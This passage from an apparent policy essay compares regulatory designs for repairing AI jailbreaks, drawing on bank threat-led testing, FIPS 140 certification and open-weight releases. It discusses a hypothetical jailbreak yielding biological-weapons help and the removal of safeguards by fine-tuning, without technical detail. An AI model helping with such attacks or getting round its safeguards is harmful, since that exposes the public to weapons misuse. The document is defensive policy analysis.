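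But a deadline encourages developers to make the fastest repair, which may block only the reported wording. Sinha and colleagues suggest borrowing a distinction from software security, where specialists catalogue general types of weakness separately from specific flaws. A regulator could give the developer a week to block a specific jailbreak, and keep the case open until the model also resisted variations the developer had not seen.

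Some cases might never close. Engineers consider Spectre, a comparable class of flaws in computer processors, unfixable in general. The industry blocks known ways of exploiting it and makes new ones harder to develop. A law on jailbreaks could likewise make a developer contain the danger by the deadline, if necessary by turning off a feature or restricting access, without requiring a permanent fix.

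A repair deadline also gives developers a reason not to look for weaknesses. If the clock starts when a company becomes aware of a jailbreak, the company can delay the deadline by not looking. The clock should start when the company receives a credible report from anyone, and the law should also require the company to do its own testing.

### Threat-led tests of European banks

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a European financial law that has applied since January 2025, requires tests without naming the attacks. Banks whose failure could endanger the financial system must undergo a threat-led penetration test (TLPT) at least every three years, according to the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025). The European Central Bank (ECB) can change this interval for the large banks it supervises. DORA and its technical standards set the legal requirements,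 and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) explains how to carry out a test that meets them. The times below come from *DORA and TLPT testing* (Buuri, 2026), a lecture by a Bank of Finland official.

| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The bank chooses the critical functions to test, sets targets for the attackers and hires specialists | Up to 6 months |
| Threat intelligence | An outside firm studies the bank and its likely attackers, and writes scenarios | 4 to 6 weeks |
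| Attack | Testers attack the live systems without the defenders' knowledge | At least 12 weeks |
| Review | Testers and defenders go over the attacks together | 10 weeks |
| Final reports | The bank completes its reports and submits them | 8 weeks |

The process takes 12 to 18 months, but the scenarios can still be recent because the testers write them during the exercise. Buuri describes criminals who broke into banks in Indonesia, in one case by connecting a small device to a network of cash machines. A security company reported the attacks in July and November 2025, and by March 2026 Buuri was using them to teach students how to write a test scenario, which did not require amending DORA.

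The tests have no pass mark, but an official from the supervising authority follows each one, and the authority can refuse to certify that the bank has met its duty if the test was not done properly. Without a pass mark, banks have one less reason to optimise for the test result, although they can still try to steer the testers towards scenarios they expect to survive.

There is decent evidence that such tests find weaknesses, but much less that they make banks safer. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 tests under Britain's similar programme, in which the attackers' tactics succeeded 469 times. Many of the weaknesses were basic, such as unpatched systems, weak passwords and staff who kept login details in spreadsheets. The Bank also warned that quick fixes often leave the underlying weakness in place. Its *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) also found continued gaps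 in firms' basic defences, according to the financial news site FIN (2024). These reports do not compare tested firms with untested ones, so the tests may have improved firms' security a lot or hardly at all.

Participants are more positive. Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), a summary of a finance industry seminar, records the view that the tests have improved technical, organisational and strategic resilience. Most of that experience comes from when the tests were voluntary. In *Biases in Threat-Led Penetration Testing*, Richter and Wellischowitsch (2025) warn that compulsory tests could become a formality without real benefits.

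One way to keep firms candid is to separate testing from punishment. A Dutch central bank official told the Dutch insurers' association, Verbond van Verzekeraars, in an interview that his testing team is separate from the bank's supervisors and does not give them the results. The tested firm reports the results itself afterwards. AI developers might also choose harder tests under this arrangement, but the public would have to trust them to report bad results accurately.

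### Where the comparison with banks fails

The timetable is the most obvious problem. Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, so a 12-month test would often end after the developer had replaced the model. The intelligence and attack stages alone take at least 16 weeks, almost four times the 30 days in the US executive order. An AI version would have to run continuously on a developer's whole service, with each new model added as it came out.

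AI testers also have less intelligence about attackers than bank testers do. Criminals attack banks every day and leave evidence that specialists can study. As far as anyone knows, very few people have tried to make a biological weapon with a chatbot, so testers would have to imagine much of what such a person might do. The banking approach suits hacking better, because criminals already use AI models to hack and developers can see some of them doing it. Even in banking, the ECB acknowledges that real attackers may have months to prepare and ignore the legal and ethical limits that bind testers.

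A bank can also fix most of the problems its testers find, because the fixes for weak passwords and unpatched software are well known. Many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix, so the same exercise would often end with a partial fix and a plan to watch for abuse.

In the bank tests, the defenders do not know that a test is under way, so the exercise shows whether they notice an attack and stop it. Most published tests of AI models measure only whether the model answers. Unannounced tests would work well for AI too. Testers could pose as ordinary customers and record how long the developer takes to detect them and close their accounts.

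### Certificates that apply to one version

When a rule approves a product in a fixed state, repairing a security flaw can leave the product without approval. This can happen under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for encryption modules. Federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive information must use certified modules. A laboratory tests a module, and government reviewers then certify that exact version. If the maker repairs a security flaw, the certificate does not cover the repaired version until the reviewers accept the change. Full reviews have often taken more than a year. Security repairs have a faster route, but until that review is complete, an agency may have to choose between a certified module with a known flaw and a repaired one without a certificate.

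The cost of recertification can also discourage repairs. In December 2013 the makers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, announced a bug that made one random-number generator in their certified module unusable. They decided not to fix it because changing a certified module required considerable expense and effort. The decision did little harm, since experts already distrusted that generator and the bug meant nobody could have been using it. Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, also certifies specific versions. It lets makers extend a certificate to cover minor changes, but major ones require a new evaluation.

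A certificate of this kind for Fable 5 would have lapsed as soon as Anthropic added its new classifier. A rule for AI models should let developers strengthen safeguards at once and retest afterwards, perhaps within 30 days. Retesting matters more for AI models than for encryption modules, because a new classifier can change a model's answers to requests that nobody thought to test. An encryption module has to produce exact, predictable results, so a laboratory can check fairly easily that a repair has not broken anything else.

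### A new attack one month after release

Suppose a developer releases a hosted model on March 1 after passing every required test. On April 1 a researcher publishes a new kind of jailbreak that gets usable answers to most questions about biological weapons. The table shows what each design would require. The monthly, weekly and seven-day periods are illustrative, and the other periods come from existing rules.

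| Design | What the developer must do | By when | Who would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-of-the-art clause (EU Code) | Reassess the risk and update its report to the AI Office | A "reasonable" time, then five business days | The AI Office |
| Minimum cost to break | Raise the cost above the minimum again | After the next measurement | The testers and the regulator |
| Minimal Standard | Nothing new, unless the attack uses listed components | After FAR.AI's next version | The public, through the leaderboard |
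| Secret test, refreshed monthly | Repair the weakness if the new test includes it | After the May 1 refresh | The testers, then the developer |
| Weekly testing after release | Confirm the failure and repair it | From about April 8, if testers add the attack at once | The developer and any outside tester |
| Repair duty with a seven-day deadline | Block the jailbreak or restrict access, and report it | April 8 | The regulator and the researcher |
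| Threat-led test, as for banks | Face the attack if the testers choose it | Up to three years later | The supervisor and the testers |
| Certificate for one version | Wait for approval of the repair, or give up the certificate | When the reviewers accept the change | The certifying body |

The repair duty produces the fastest response with a definite date. Under the minimum-cost rule, anyone can copy the published jailbreak for almost nothing from April 1, but the official cost figure stays the same until somebody measures it again. Under the state-of-the-art clause, the developer did nothing wrong in releasing the model, because no competent tester knew the attack in March, so its liability depends on what it does in April.

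Now suppose a criminal finds the jailbreak on April 1 and tells nobody. The seven-day clock never starts, and the AI Office learns nothing. Weekly tests help only if the testers independently discover the same technique. The developer's best chance is to notice suspicious use. None of the testing designs requires this, though a threat-led exercise would have shown how well the developer could do it. A repair deadline therefore needs a separate duty to monitor for misuse, and regulators need a way to check that the monitoring works.

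### Released model weights

These repairs all assume that the developer still controls the model. If the developer published the weights on March 1, people would have copies by April 1. The developer could release a better-protected version within a week, but nobody would have to use it. Sinha and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models must defend them against attackers with complete access, and cannot remove a weakness from copies they have already released.

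An attacker with the weights may not need the new jailbreak. FAR.AI's researchers have removed safeguards from open-weight models, and from some proprietary ones, by fine-tuning them. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, a company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can stop offering it.

A testing rule for models with released weights therefore has to apply before release. If it sets a minimum cost to break the model, that figure would have to include the cost of fine-tuning, which FAR.AI's leaderboard does not measure because it covers only hosted models. The rule could also require the developer to offer the model as a hosted service for a trial period first. In the example, a three-month trial would have caught the jailbreak but a three-week one would not, and no trial is long enough to catch every attack.

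Measuring what the model can do with its safeguards removed is the more dependable test. A new jailbreak would do little harm if the model could not meaningfully help anyone make a weapon even without safeguards. But if it could, a good score on an earlier test of its safeguards would offer the public little protection, because any user could remove them.

Applied strictly, that test would keep the most capable models closed. Researchers could not study them freely, and customers who want to run a model on their own computers would have to use weaker ones. Lawmakers could limit these drawbacks by applying the test to only a few capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. They could also exempt models that add nothing to what people can already do with other released models, but one careless release would then exempt every later model that adds nothing beyond it.

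After release, the developer can still warn companies that host copies of the model so they can add their own filters. Sinha and colleagues expect warnings about open models to need more coordination and longer periods of confidentiality than usual. A rule that lets researchers publish a jailbreak after 90 days gives the developer of a hosted model time to repair the model first. Existing copies of released weights would still be unrepaired after 90 days, so publication would give attackers a technique that works on them indefinitely.
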